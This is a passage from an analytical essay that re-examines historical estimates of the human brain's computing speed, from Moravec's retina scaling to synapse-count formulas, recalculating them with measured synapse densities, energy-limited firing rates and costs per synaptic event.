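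This is backwards. Multiplying a retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, or 10^12 to 10^13 instructions per second. By Sandberg's ratio, Moravec's 10^14 is therefore ten to a hundred times too large. The neuron ratio can't justify a higher figure, though his point about the dense cortex could, as could his separate estimate from signals between groups of cortical cells. For 10^14 to be one or two orders of magnitude too small, with 10^11 neurons in the brain, the average brain neuron would have to do the work of 1,000 to 10,000 retinal neurons.

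Moravec did not mention the slip in his reply. He agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer programs to compare it with. But he defended volume, or equivalently mass, as a far better basis than neuron count. He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy, so he expected it to maximise the computation a given volume of tissue performs. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

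Moravec's example is only an illustration, and it doesn't fully account for his estimate. If every neuron in the brain did as much computation as 50 in the retina, the total would be 10^9 × 1,000 × 50 = 5 × 10^13 instructions per second, half of his figure. The large neuron in the example also has four times as many synapses as the 50 small ones combined, so Moravec was evidently not assuming that computation is proportional to the number of synapses either.

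His evolutionary argument has some force, because an animal that could do the same computing with less tissue would save weight and energy, and natural selection should favour it. But some tissue does other necessary work, so not every cubic centimetre performs the same number of instructions per second. White matter makes up around 40% of the brain's volume and consists of bundles of insulated fibres that mostly carry signals between distant regions. Scaling by volume treats it as doing as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina's circuits. Leaving it out would reduce the estimate by about 40%, which is small compared with the disagreement over the ratio.

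Neuron counts can be more misleading. The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, most of them very small, but makes up only about a tenth of its mass. Scaling by neuron count therefore assigns it about 80% of the brain's computing, compared with about 10% when scaling by mass. The 80% figure is hard to believe, and on this point Moravec's distrust of neuron counts seems justified.

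However, he didn't apply his own rule consistently. The 1998 paper uses its average of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron to rate a housefly, which has 100,000 neurons, at 100 MIPS. This scales by neuron count and assumes that a fly's neuron does as much computing as a human's. The same paper's figures give only ten instructions per second for each neuron in the human retina, a rate that would put the fly at 1 MIPS.

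The Edge essay has the same problem. In it, Moravec justified extending the retinal calculation by saying that most of the brain remains mysterious, but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. Applying this assumption about neurons to the retinal figures gives 10^12 instructions per second for the whole brain, or about 3 × 10^12 if the photoreceptors are left out. To reach 10^14, a brain neuron would have to do far more than a retinal one, and the only reason Moravec gave for supposing that it does is that it is larger.

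### How typical the retina is

Moravec accepted that his estimate could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue. The estimate could also be too low, because the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent and evolution may have found better designs there. He offered no way to decide between these possibilities or estimate the size of either effect.

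According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), the retina is also probably less plastic (less easily changed by experience) than other circuits in the brain, although it adjusts to the light and to the statistics of its surroundings over seconds to minutes. An estimate scaled up from the retina is therefore weak evidence of what is needed to match a brain that is constantly learning. Moravec's comparison programs for edges and motion don't include the computation needed for learning.

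The extra computation needed for learning may not be very large. Carlsmith notes that gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, takes about twice as many operations as running the network. Several other models of learning in the brain also imply fairly small increases, though there is no agreement on how the brain learns, and some researchers are open to much larger ones. If learning doubled the computation, that would affect the estimate less than the choice between scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume. Carlsmith nevertheless gives less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain.

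### Checking the result against chess

Since the scaling ratio was so uncertain, Moravec also used the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov to support his estimate in the 1998 paper. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS at chess was about 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and Kasparov played nearly as well. Moravec thought it plausible that a human brain could apply itself to "the strange problems of chess" with 1/30 efficiency.

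The chess comparison supports many other estimates of the brain's power about equally well. If the brain runs at 10^13 instructions per second, or 10 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency at chess was 30%. If it runs at 10^15, his efficiency was 0.3%. Nobody has measured how much of a grandmaster's brain power goes into chess, so there is no reason to prefer 3%, the efficiency implied by 10^14, to either figure. Only the lowest estimate, 10^12, looks ruled out, because Kasparov would have needed three times the power of his entire brain.

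Moravec's comparison with Deep Blue depends on how well the machine used its speed. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions, and later programs outplayed it on ordinary computers while examining far fewer. Moravec's scale rates a task by the smallest computer that can do it, and chess at Kasparov's level turned out to need much less than 3 million MIPS. Suppose a better program needs 30,000 MIPS. Then a brain of 10^12 instructions per second would have to apply itself to chess with 3% efficiency, the same figure Moravec found plausible for a brain a hundred times as powerful.

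Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the 1998 exchange, took the figure of 3 million MIPS as a sign that the necessary hardware might already be affordable. He guessed that each of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators would fit on a $20 reprogrammable chip, so an engineer could add all 256 to a desktop computer for less than $6,000. The machine would not be limited to chess, because the chips could be reprogrammed. He reasoned that the hardware for human-level AI would then exist, and the rest would be "merely" a matter of programming.

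But a speed achieved on chess may not carry over to other work. In the same exchange, Moravec described trying to run his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors working in parallel. He tried half a dozen versions on 4,096 processors but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation, because the processors spent so long passing data to one another.

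### Checking the result against memory

Moravec's other check compared speed with memory. He observed that most computers, from the earliest electronic machines to the supercomputers of the 1990s, have had about one megabyte (a million bytes) of memory for every MIPS of speed. He assumed that the brain stores its memories mainly in its synapses, at about one byte each. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would then hold 100 million megabytes, and at one megabyte per MIPS it should run at 100 million MIPS, the same figure he had obtained from the retina.

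Unlike the chess comparison, this calculation produces its own estimate without relying on the retina, but its inputs are rough. Moravec introduced the figure of one byte per synapse with "lets say", though Sandberg thought that experience with simulated neural networks supported it. At one bit per synapse, the result falls to 12.5 million MIPS. Merkle put the number of synapses at 10^15, which at one byte each would raise the result to a billion MIPS.

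The ratio of memory to speed is the weakest part of the argument. By Moravec's own account, it reflects what customers want. A machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its entire memory, "a nice human interval", and buyers keep the ratio near that level by spending their next dollar on whichever they are short of. Machines built for other purposes have very different ratios. Audio and video processors have many MIPS per megabyte, and automatic data libraries have many megabytes per MIPS.

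The ratio of memory to speed varied a good deal even among ordinary personal computers. Moravec gives the example of a series of Apple Macintoshes that all ran at half a MIPS. The first had an eighth of a megabyte of memory and the last had four, so the ratio rose 32-fold, from 0.25 to 8 megabytes per MIPS. He considered the first fast but limited to small programs, and the last intolerably slow. If the brain's ratio fell anywhere in that range, its 100 million megabytes would correspond to a speed between 12.5 million and 400 million MIPS.

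Moravec also saw support for his scale in the behaviour of robots. The computers that controlled commercial robots ranked at about the level of insects, and he found that the robots behaved like insects on simple tasks. Robots that follow a buried wire or steer by bar codes get lost when something disturbs their markers, much as ants do when their scent trail is broken and moths do when they mistake a streetlight for the moon.

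The resemblance is real, but it is too loose to distinguish between estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Moravec's own ratings of animals changed by that much for the same behavior. In 2004 he rated a guppy at about 1,000 MIPS, or a billion computer operations per second, and in 2009 he rated it at about 10,000 MIPS.

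## Counting synapses and multiplying by firing rates

The synapse-counting method needs neither a robot-vision program nor a scaling ratio. It multiplies four numbers:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × operations per synaptic event.

Multiplying the first three numbers gives synaptic events per second, and the fourth converts those events into computer operations. Most of the forecasters set the fourth number at one without much argument.

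Kurzweil's 1999 estimate is a simple example. He assumed that the brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

### The estimates and their arithmetic

Merkle stated his version in one sentence in 1989, and Mead made nearly the same calculation a year later. Carlsmith quotes other versions by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, and Rahul Sarpeshkar, an electrical engineer. Bostrom counted bits, and Sandberg counted links between small groups of neurons.

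| Author | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Counted per event | Product of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 "complex operation" | 10^17 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit | 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 7.5 | 1 synaptic operation | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^14 links | 100 | 1 instruction | 10^16 |
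| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |

Mead assumed 10^16 synapses, each receiving ten pulses per second. That gives a total of 10^17 pulses per second, but he wrote 10^16. Carlsmith noticed that something was wrong with the calculation.

The rest of Mead's argument suggests that the total is right and the synapse count is wrong. A 1990 microprocessor performed 10 million operations per second on one watt, which is 10^-7 joules per operation. Mead expected the best possible chips to be a hundred times more efficient, at 10^-9 joules per operation, and estimated that a machine built from them would need 10 megawatts to match a brain. Ten megawatts divided by 10^-9 joules per operation is 10^16 operations per second. If he meant that total, he was assuming 10^15 synapses, and his inputs were the same as Merkle's.

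Bostrom's inputs give 2.5 × 10^17, and he wrote 10^17, the nearest power of ten. The difference hardly affects his argument, since he thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower.

Sarpeshkar's figure is ambiguous because he placed 2.4 × 10^14 synapses "in each cortex of the brain". If he meant each half of the cortex, the total doubles to 3.6 × 10^15. But in 2010 he gave the same number of synapses, 240 trillion, for the whole brain, which favours the lower total.

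Freitas took a further step. He started with 10^10 neurons, a tenth of the usual figure, and arrived at 10^14 bits per second. The largest supercomputers handled numbers 64 bits long, so he divided by 64 and concluded that the brain was worth "about one teraflop", or 10^12 FLOP/s. (The division gives 1.6 × 10^12.)

Sandberg began with 30 billion cells in the cortex and grouped them into columns, clusters of about 100 neurons that he took to represent a single "unit of cognition". That makes 3 × 10^8 columns, which he rounded to 10^8. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^8 × 10^6 = 10^14 links, and at 100 spikes per second each, they carry 10^16 spikes per second. Without the rounding, the total would be nine times as high, because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, and 3 × 10^8 columns would have 9 × 10^14 links.

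Similar calculations circulated among futurists on the Extropians mailing list, with even less agreement. Leitl (1997), in *UPLOAD*, assumed 10^15 synapses and 100 computer operations per synapse per millisecond, which gives 10^20 operations per second. Eleven months later, Witham (1997), in *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, assumed 10^13 synapses and 100 calculations per synapse per second, which gives 10^15. Because of these different assumptions, the two estimates differ by a factor of 100,000.

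Several of the published totals cluster around 10^16, but this is weak evidence that 10^16 is right. As Carlsmith points out, estimates of this kind all rest on the same basic approach, so a flaw in that approach would undermine all of them. They also drew on much the same textbook figures.

### The honeybee

In *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* (1993), the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland gave a far higher figure, even though it was for an insect. They wanted to persuade engineers that they could learn from brains. They estimated that a honeybee's brain, with about a million neurons, performs "about 10 teraflops", or 10^13 FLOP/s. The most powerful computers of the time were approaching 10 gigaflops, a thousandth of that.

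At this rate, each of the bee's neurons performs 10^7 operations per second, and a human brain with 10^11 neurons of the same kind would perform 10^18. Sejnowski and Churchland did not draw this conclusion. Their starting figure is also uncertain, because they explained 10 teraflops in brackets as "a thousand gigaflops", which is one teraflop. If they meant one teraflop, the human figure is 10^17.

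They called the estimate "rough and conservative" but showed no calculation. It doesn't look conservative. Its rate of 10^7 operations per second per neuron is four times what Bostrom's inputs imply and, assuming a brain of 10^11 neurons, a hundred times Merkle's rate. It is 10,000 times the rate Moravec allowed for a housefly neuron. At one operation per synaptic event, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would have to fire 1,000 times per second continuously to reach it.

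The figure doesn't match the computation needed for a detailed simulation either. According to Sejnowski and Churchland, a powerful workstation took minutes to simulate one millisecond of one neuron's activity. At 10 million operations per second, Mead's figure for a microprocessor, two minutes is 1.2 × 10^9 operations. A full second of the neuron's activity would then take about 10^12 operations, which is 100,000 times their rate per neuron for the bee. The estimate therefore falls between a count of synaptic events and a full simulation, and it is hard to give it much weight without knowing what they counted.

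### Where the inputs came from

The figure of 10^11 neurons was a convention, and some authors used a higher one. Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, give a range of 10^11 to 10^12, citing Mead among others, and note that recent data favour the lower end. Mead's printed figure of 10^16 synapses may come from multiplying 10^12 neurons by 10,000 synapses each, although his energy calculation points to 10^15.

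Merkle cited *Principles of Neural Science*, a standard textbook by Eric Kandel and James Schwartz. A later edition, which Carlsmith quotes, gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for the average neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. The forecasters picked different points in this range. Kurzweil used 1,000 per neuron, Bostrom used 5,000, and Merkle's total implies 10,000 per neuron for a brain of 10^11 neurons.

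Merkle, Mead, Freitas and Sarpeshkar used firing rates of about ten per second, roughly the rate physiologists recorded in active neurons. Other estimates used rates of 100 or more per second, which seem to be based on how quickly a neuron or a connection can change.

Kurzweil's figure of 200 is a maximum rate. In 2005 he explained that connections have a "reset time of five milliseconds", which limits each one to at most 200 operations per second. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* already gives the resulting total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, in a column that dates from about 1992, since it places the year 2012 about 20 years ahead. Kurzweil repeated the total after 1999. In the interview *The Singularity*, he describes the brain's connections as "a hundred trillion things going on at the same time", which suggests that he imagined all of them working constantly.

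Bostrom likewise treated his 100 Hz as equivalent to tracking the brain's activity in steps of 10 milliseconds. He conceded that capturing the exact timing of a neuron's inputs might require one-millisecond steps, which would multiply his estimate by ten. He left the estimate unchanged because he thought his other figures were too high. Leitl used one-millisecond steps, which gave 1,000 events per second at every synapse.

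These numbers make sense as update rates for a computer program. A program that recalculates every synapse at fixed intervals does the same work whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith calculates that simulating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in one-millisecond steps would take 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Shorter steps would raise this number without making the neurons fire more often, and a program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive can skip nearly all of these updates. Bostrom and Kurzweil, however, presented their totals as the brain's own capacity, and Bostrom called 100 Hz an average frequency.

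The high figure also appears in journalism. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, quotes *MIT Technology Review* as saying that neurons fire "around 100 times per second or so".

### Measured neurons and synapses

The conventional figure of 10^11 neurons was roughly right. In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues counted an average of 86.1 billion in adult male brains, plus or minus about 8 billion. Most of the forecasters' estimates were therefore about 16% too high, while Freitas and Witham's figure of 10^10 was too low by a factor of nearly nine.

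Counting synapses is harder. They measure 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers can see them only with an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death. The usual approach is to count them in small samples of tissue and multiply by volume. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used a density of 7 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre of cortex. The average human cortex has a surface of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, so:

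190,000 × 2.5 × 7 × 10^8 = 3.3 × 10^14 synapses.

The density estimates agree well, at 6 to 8 × 10^8, but the surface area ranges from about 160,000 to 250,000 square millimetres, and much of this is real variation between people. Combining the two ranges gives between 2.4 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex. Lennie also mentions an older measurement of a single brain that found about twice the cortical volume he used, which would double his synapse count.

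Direct reconstruction of human tissue has so far given a lower density. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, made from electron-microscope images, with roughly 150 million synapses. At that density, the volume Lennie used would contain 7 × 10^13 synapses. The sample came from one patient and software identified the synapses, so this count is too weak a basis for replacing the older ones, though it does make Merkle's 10^15 look less likely.

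Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron can give a badly wrong total if the two numbers describe different parts of the brain. Lennie's figures imply 17,500 synapses per cortical neuron, more than the textbook maximum. Multiplying this by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives 1.5 × 10^15 synapses, over four times the cortical total. This is too high because about 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of the neurons there have comparatively few synapses. If the cortex held all the brain's synapses, the average over 86 billion neurons would be 3,900. The true average is higher because other regions have synapses too, so Bostrom's 5,000 was a reasonable choice.

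### How often neurons fire

A neuron can fire 100 times per second. In slices of human cortex, one fast type reached a mean rate of 338 Hz. Lennie notes that neurons in monkeys performing a task can reach 100 Hz, "at least for a short time". Such bursts add very little to the average rate. If a neuron sends ten spikes in a fifth of a second and then stays silent for the rest of the minute, it fires at 50 Hz during the burst but averages 0.17 Hz over the minute. The rate in the formula should be this average over time, taken across all neurons, including those that hardly ever fire.

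According to Carlsmith, recordings in living brains mostly give firing rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. A study of visual cortex cited by AI Impacts found averages of 3 to 4 spikes per second in cats and 14 to 18 in macaques. Merkle's figure of 10 per second looks sensible on that evidence.

However, researchers using electrodes usually find neurons by detecting their spikes, so they tend to miss the quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. If 90% never fired and the rest averaged 4 Hz, the overall average would be only 0.4 Hz. *Optimizing BCPNN Learning Rule for Memory Access* (2020), a paper on a brain-inspired learning network, gives a larger gap for the cortical areas that handle memory and thought, where neurons recorded as active average about 20 Hz but the whole population probably averages around 0.1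 Hz.

Lennie avoided the sampling problem by asking how many spikes the cortex can afford. Each spike lets ions leak across the cell's membrane, and pumping them back costs a human cortical neuron about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. After subtracting the cortex's other expenses, he had 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute left to pay for spikes. The cortex has 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, so the average rate is:

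3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 × 1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) = 0.16 spikes per second.

At this rate, only about one cortical neuron in 312 can fire strongly (at 50 Hz) at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

Unlike most of Lennie's inputs, the share of energy that goes to the ion pump strongly affects his result, although he judged that no single source of error would change it much. He assumed 50%, and published values run from 40% to 60%. By his own figures, the firing rate would be 0.30 Hz at 60% and 0.02 Hz at 40%, a fifteenfold difference. When he combined several assumptions that all reduce the energy each spike uses or increase the energy available, the rate rose to 0.94 Hz.

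An average of 100 Hz is far outside this range. At that rate, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy, or about seven times what the whole body uses. Even at 10 Hz, which is about 60 times Lennie's best estimate, the cortex would need nearly four times the energy the entire brain normally uses.

Some neuroscientists still use 10 Hz. Konrad Kording suggested it to Carlsmith, while Anthony Zador used 1 Hz. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 Hz, giving most weight to the energy evidence.

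Lennie's figure covers only the cortex. AI Impacts extended it to the whole brain by assuming that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume times its firing rate. The cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, and AI Impacts assumed it fills 80% of the volume, which gives an average of 0.29 Hz for the whole brain. The proportionality assumption is crude, since most of the cortex's energy goes to things other than spikes. The 80% share is also doubtful. Lennie put the cortex at only 37% of the brain by weight, and using that share instead gives 0.13 Hz. AI Impacts itself had little confidence in the result.

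*Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025) gives a higher estimate of about 1 Hz for the whole brain, with much lower rates in higher cortical areas than near the senses. The calculation assumes that the brain runs on about 10 watts and spends more than half of that on generating spikes. In Lennie's budget, restoring the ions that spikes let through takes only 13% of the cortex's energy. This difference in the share of energy spent on spikes explains much of the remaining disagreement about firing rates.

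### Spikes that release no transmitter

A spike that arrives at a synapse often has no effect on the next cell, because the synapse releases its chemical transmitter only some of the time. The chance of release ranges from less than 10% at some synapses to more than 90% at others. Lennie assumed that half of all arriving spikes fail to trigger a release. He considered this cautious, because experiments near body temperature had found failure rates below 20% when spikes were infrequent.

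The synapse-counting formula has no term for failed transmissions, and Sarpeshkar stated that he treated every synapse as "always operational". With a failure rate of 50%, only half the synaptic events counted in each estimate pass on a signal.

Synaptic failures also reduce the energy used per spike, so the same amount of energy supports more spikes. In Lennie's calculation, the average firing rate is 0.12 Hz if 20% of spikes arriving at a synapse fail to transmit a signal, and 0.24 Hz if 80% fail. Each synapse then transmits 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.10 signals per second in the first case and 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.05 in the second, so quadrupling the failure rate only halves the number of signals transmitted.

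The purpose of the estimate determines whether to count failures, in which a spike arrives but the synapse does not respond. Failures send no signal to the receiving cell, but a program that imitated them would still have to decide, for each arriving spike, whether the synapse responds. Most neural-network models leave them out.

### The estimates with measured inputs

The table below replaces each author's synapse count with 3.3 × 10^14 and each firing rate with Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 Hz. It keeps each author's count per event and makes no deduction for failures.

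| Author | Original total | With measured inputs | Original ÷ new total at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^13 to 3.3 × 10^14 | 30 |
| Mead, total as printed | 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^13 to 3.3 × 10^14 | 30 |
| Freitas, in bits | 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^13 to 3.3 × 10^14 | 0.3 |
| Sarpeshkar | 1.8 × 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^13 to 3.3 × 10^14 | 5 |
| Sandberg | 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^13 to 3.3 × 10^14 | 30 |
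| Bostrom, in bits | 2.5 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^15 | 150 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^13 to 3.3 × 10^14 | 60 |

At 0.1 Hz, the numbers in the last column are ten times as large. Only Freitas's original total falls inside the corrected range, because two errors largely cancelled out. He used about a thirtieth of the measured number of synapses and a firing rate at least ten times too high. His final figure becomes 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

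Sandberg based his estimate on the number of links between cortical columns. Lennie's 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons would form 1.9 × 10^8 columns of 100 neurons each. If each column connected to 1% of the others, there would be 3.6 × 10^14 links, almost exactly the measured number of synapses. Each link would therefore be about one synapse, carrying one neuron's spikes at 0.1 to 1 Hz.

Sandberg's 100 Hz would be a fair average for the combined output of a column of 100 neurons that each fire once per second, but one synapse cannot carry all of that output. This average may be too high even for a whole column. In the *BCPNN* paper, only five to ten large cells in each column send signals over long distances, and the column's maximum output is 100 Hz, when five of those cells each fire at 20 Hz.

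The only input to correct in the bee estimate is the number of human neurons. Using 86 billion gives 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or a tenth of that if the bee's brain performs only one teraflop.

The synapse count in the table covers only the cortex, so the totals for the whole brain should be somewhat higher. Using 10^15 synapses, the top of the textbook range, would triple every figure. But with more synapses, each spike also uses more energy. In Lennie's breakdown, synapses account for about 61% of the energy used by a spike. If the cortex had three times as many synapses, each spike would use 2.2 times as much energy, and the firing rate that the energy supply can sustain would fall from 0.16 to 0.07 Hz. The number of synaptic events would rise by only about a third. Combining the highest synapse count with the highest firing rate therefore probably overestimates the total.

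Later estimates don't all agree with the corrected range. In 2012 Martins and colleagues estimated spike traffic separately for different types of neuron in different regions and arrived at 4.3 × 10^15 synaptic events per second. With 3.3 × 10^14 synapses, the average firing rate would have to be 13 Hz, the rate at which, by Lennie's figures, the cortex would use more energy than the whole body. With 10^15 synapses it would have to be 4.3 Hz, still above nearly all the energy-based estimates. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark used one spike per second and multiplied it by 10^11 neurons with 10,000 connections each to get 10^15.

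The correction changes Bostrom's argument more than anyone else's. He had attributed the thousandfold gap between his 10^17 and Moravec's 10^14 to redundancy. With measured inputs and his own five bits per signal, his upper bound falls to between 1.7 × 10^14 and 1.7 × 10^15, so redundancy has to explain at most a factor of 17. Nearly all the rest of the gap came from his assumption that the average neuron fires 100 times per second.

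## How many computer operations one synaptic event is worth

Measured synapse counts and firing rates give the human cortex between 3.3 × 10^13 and 3.3 × 10^14 synaptic events per second. To convert this into a computer speed, a forecaster has to decide how many operations each event is worth. Most forecasters in the 1990s assumed one, though Freitas counted one bit and Bostrom five bits. Other proposals range from a small fraction of an operation to several million.

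### Bits and operations

A bit is a unit of information, and a single computer operation can process many bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers, for example, is one operation that takes in 16 bits. Bostrom's inputs give 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, and he counted each bit as one operation. Counting each signal as one operation instead gives 5 × 10^16 operations per second. The figure falls to 2.5 × 10^16 at ten bits per instruction, Moravec's rate for the PDP-10, and to 3.9 × 10^15 at Freitas's 64 bits per operation.

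Neither Bostrom's nor Freitas's conversion matches what a program does when a spike arrives. The program looks up the synaptic weight and adds it to the receiving neuron's voltage. Bostrom didn't explain his five bits, but they make most sense as the precision of that weight. One study that Carlsmith cites puts the precision at 4.7 bits or more, and others put it as low as a quarter of a bit. The program does one addition whether the weight has five bits or eight, so Bostrom counted too many operations. Freitas counted too few, because although a 64-bit word can hold 64 spikes, the computer still has to add 64 different weights. At best it could pack eight 8-bit additions into one 64-bit operation.

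Mead pointed out that a typical digital operation switches about 10,000 transistors. He also thought that a single transistor might compute something loosely comparable to a synapse. His 10^16 synaptic events per second are worth 10^12 digital operations per second if each event counts as one transistor switching, or 10^16 if each counts as a whole digital operation.

A digital circuit needs the 10,000 transistors because it represents every voltage as a one or a zero and has to build addition and multiplication from logic gates. In an analog circuit, currents that flow into the same wire add up by themselves, so a few transistors can do the work of a synapse. Predictions of when ordinary computers will match the brain have to account for the extra digital hardware, so one digital addition per synaptic event is a sensible starting point.

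### Timing and dendrites

Counting a synaptic event as a single addition leaves out how the synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. In 2010 Sarpeshkar allowed 40 floating-point operations per event for this. His total for the brain, which also covers learning and determining whether a neuron fires, was at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 50 operations for each of his 1.2 × 10^15 events per second. Carlsmith used 100 per event as a high value, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and anything else he might have missed. Two of the experts he consulted thought a model could summarise the rise and fade with little computation or leave it out.

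Simulating precise spike timing can also increase the number of operations needed. Bostrom thought that one-millisecond time steps, which would raise his estimate tenfold, would be fine enough for all but perhaps a few special tasks, such as locating a sound by comparing what the two ears hear. Even a program that handles synapses only when spikes arrive has to update each neuron's voltage at every step to check whether it fires.

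Carlsmith gives operation counts for two standard neuron models. The integrate-and-fire model, which adds up inputs until they reach a threshold, takes 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the membrane, takes about 1,200. By Lennie's figures, the average cortical neuron has 17,500 synapses, so at 1 Hz it receives 17.5 spikes per millisecond. Updating the voltage therefore adds less than one operation per event in the integrate-and-fire model and about 70 in the Hodgkin-Huxley model. At 0.1 Hz, the number of operations per event is ten times as high.

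Both models, in their usual form, treat the neuron as a single point. In real neurons, most synapses lie along the dendrites, and several inputs arriving together on one branch can set off a local spike. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews what these spikes add to computation in pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. In models of large human cells, about 25 branches can produce such spikes independently at the same time, compared with 14 in the rat. Some human dendrites compute the "exclusive or" function, responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit that adds weighted inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute this function.

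In 2005 Kurzweil allowed about 1,000 calculations per event for interactions within dendrites, which raised his estimate from 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second. He offered the higher figure as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's mind.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect a much smaller increase. Carlsmith illustrates it with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 operations, and a final threshold step takes perhaps ten more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own ten-operation step, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree cannot have more branches than inputs, so dendrites can multiply the number of operations by about eleven at most.

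However, this argument counts one operation for every synapse at every time step. If synapses need computation only when a spike arrives, the branches can account for most of the total. At 1 Hz, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives one spike per millisecond. Updating 100 branches every millisecond then takes about 1,000 operations per spike, which happens to match Kurzweil's figure. But a human cell with 25 branches and 17,500 synapses needs about 275 operations per millisecond for its branches, or only 16 per event at 1 Hz and 160 at 0.1 Hz. Kurzweil's 1,000 looks high for that cell at either rate.

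### Artificial networks fitted to single neurons

Another way to measure a neuron's complexity is to find the smallest artificial network that can predict its output. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published the best-known study of this kind in 2021. They fed random spikes through 1,278 input channels into a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, then trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes to the millisecond.

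The network in their 2020 preprint had seven layers with 128 channels each, and looked back over 35 milliseconds at every layer. According to Carlsmith, it explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its cost for each millisecond, in multiplications that each come with an addition, is:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million
other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million.

That is about 9 million per millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. At 17,500 synaptic events per second, it comes to 1.1 million operations per event.

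Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only when the transmitter arrives and the membrane voltage is already raised. They make the effect of one input depend on others nearby. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) reports that the network needs five to eight hidden layers, or one if the simulated cell has no NMDA receptors.

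The researchers who built the earlier network expected that a much smaller one might work, and they were right. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a model with about 20 internal memory values that fade at different rates. With about 53,000 adjustable parameters, it matched the accuracy of the earlier network, which had 10 million. A version that first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch might, needed only 5,329 parameters.

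The study scored each model's spike predictions by the chance that it would rate a millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a millisecond without. Guessing scores 0.5. The 5,329-parameter model scored 0.9915, while a basic integrate-and-fire model with 1,280 parameters scored 0.91 and had more than three times the voltage error. The basic model, which simply adds up its inputs, therefore misses a good deal of what this cell does, but the larger one, about four times its size, captures most of it.

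At two operations per parameter per millisecond, the small model needs about 10^7 FLOP/s, or 600 operations per event. This conversion is rough because the simulated cell had far fewer than 17,500 inputs. Even so, a better design reduced the apparent complexity of the same cell by a factor of nearly 2,000. The table multiplies each value by 3.3 × 10^14 events per second, the cortical total at 1 Hz.

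| Basis | Operations per event | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 64 bits per operation | 1/64 | 5 × 10^12 |
| One addition | 1 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 50 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, high value | 100 | 3.3 × 10^16 |
| Spieler and colleagues, smallest accurate model | 600 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1,000 | 3.3 × 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10^20 |

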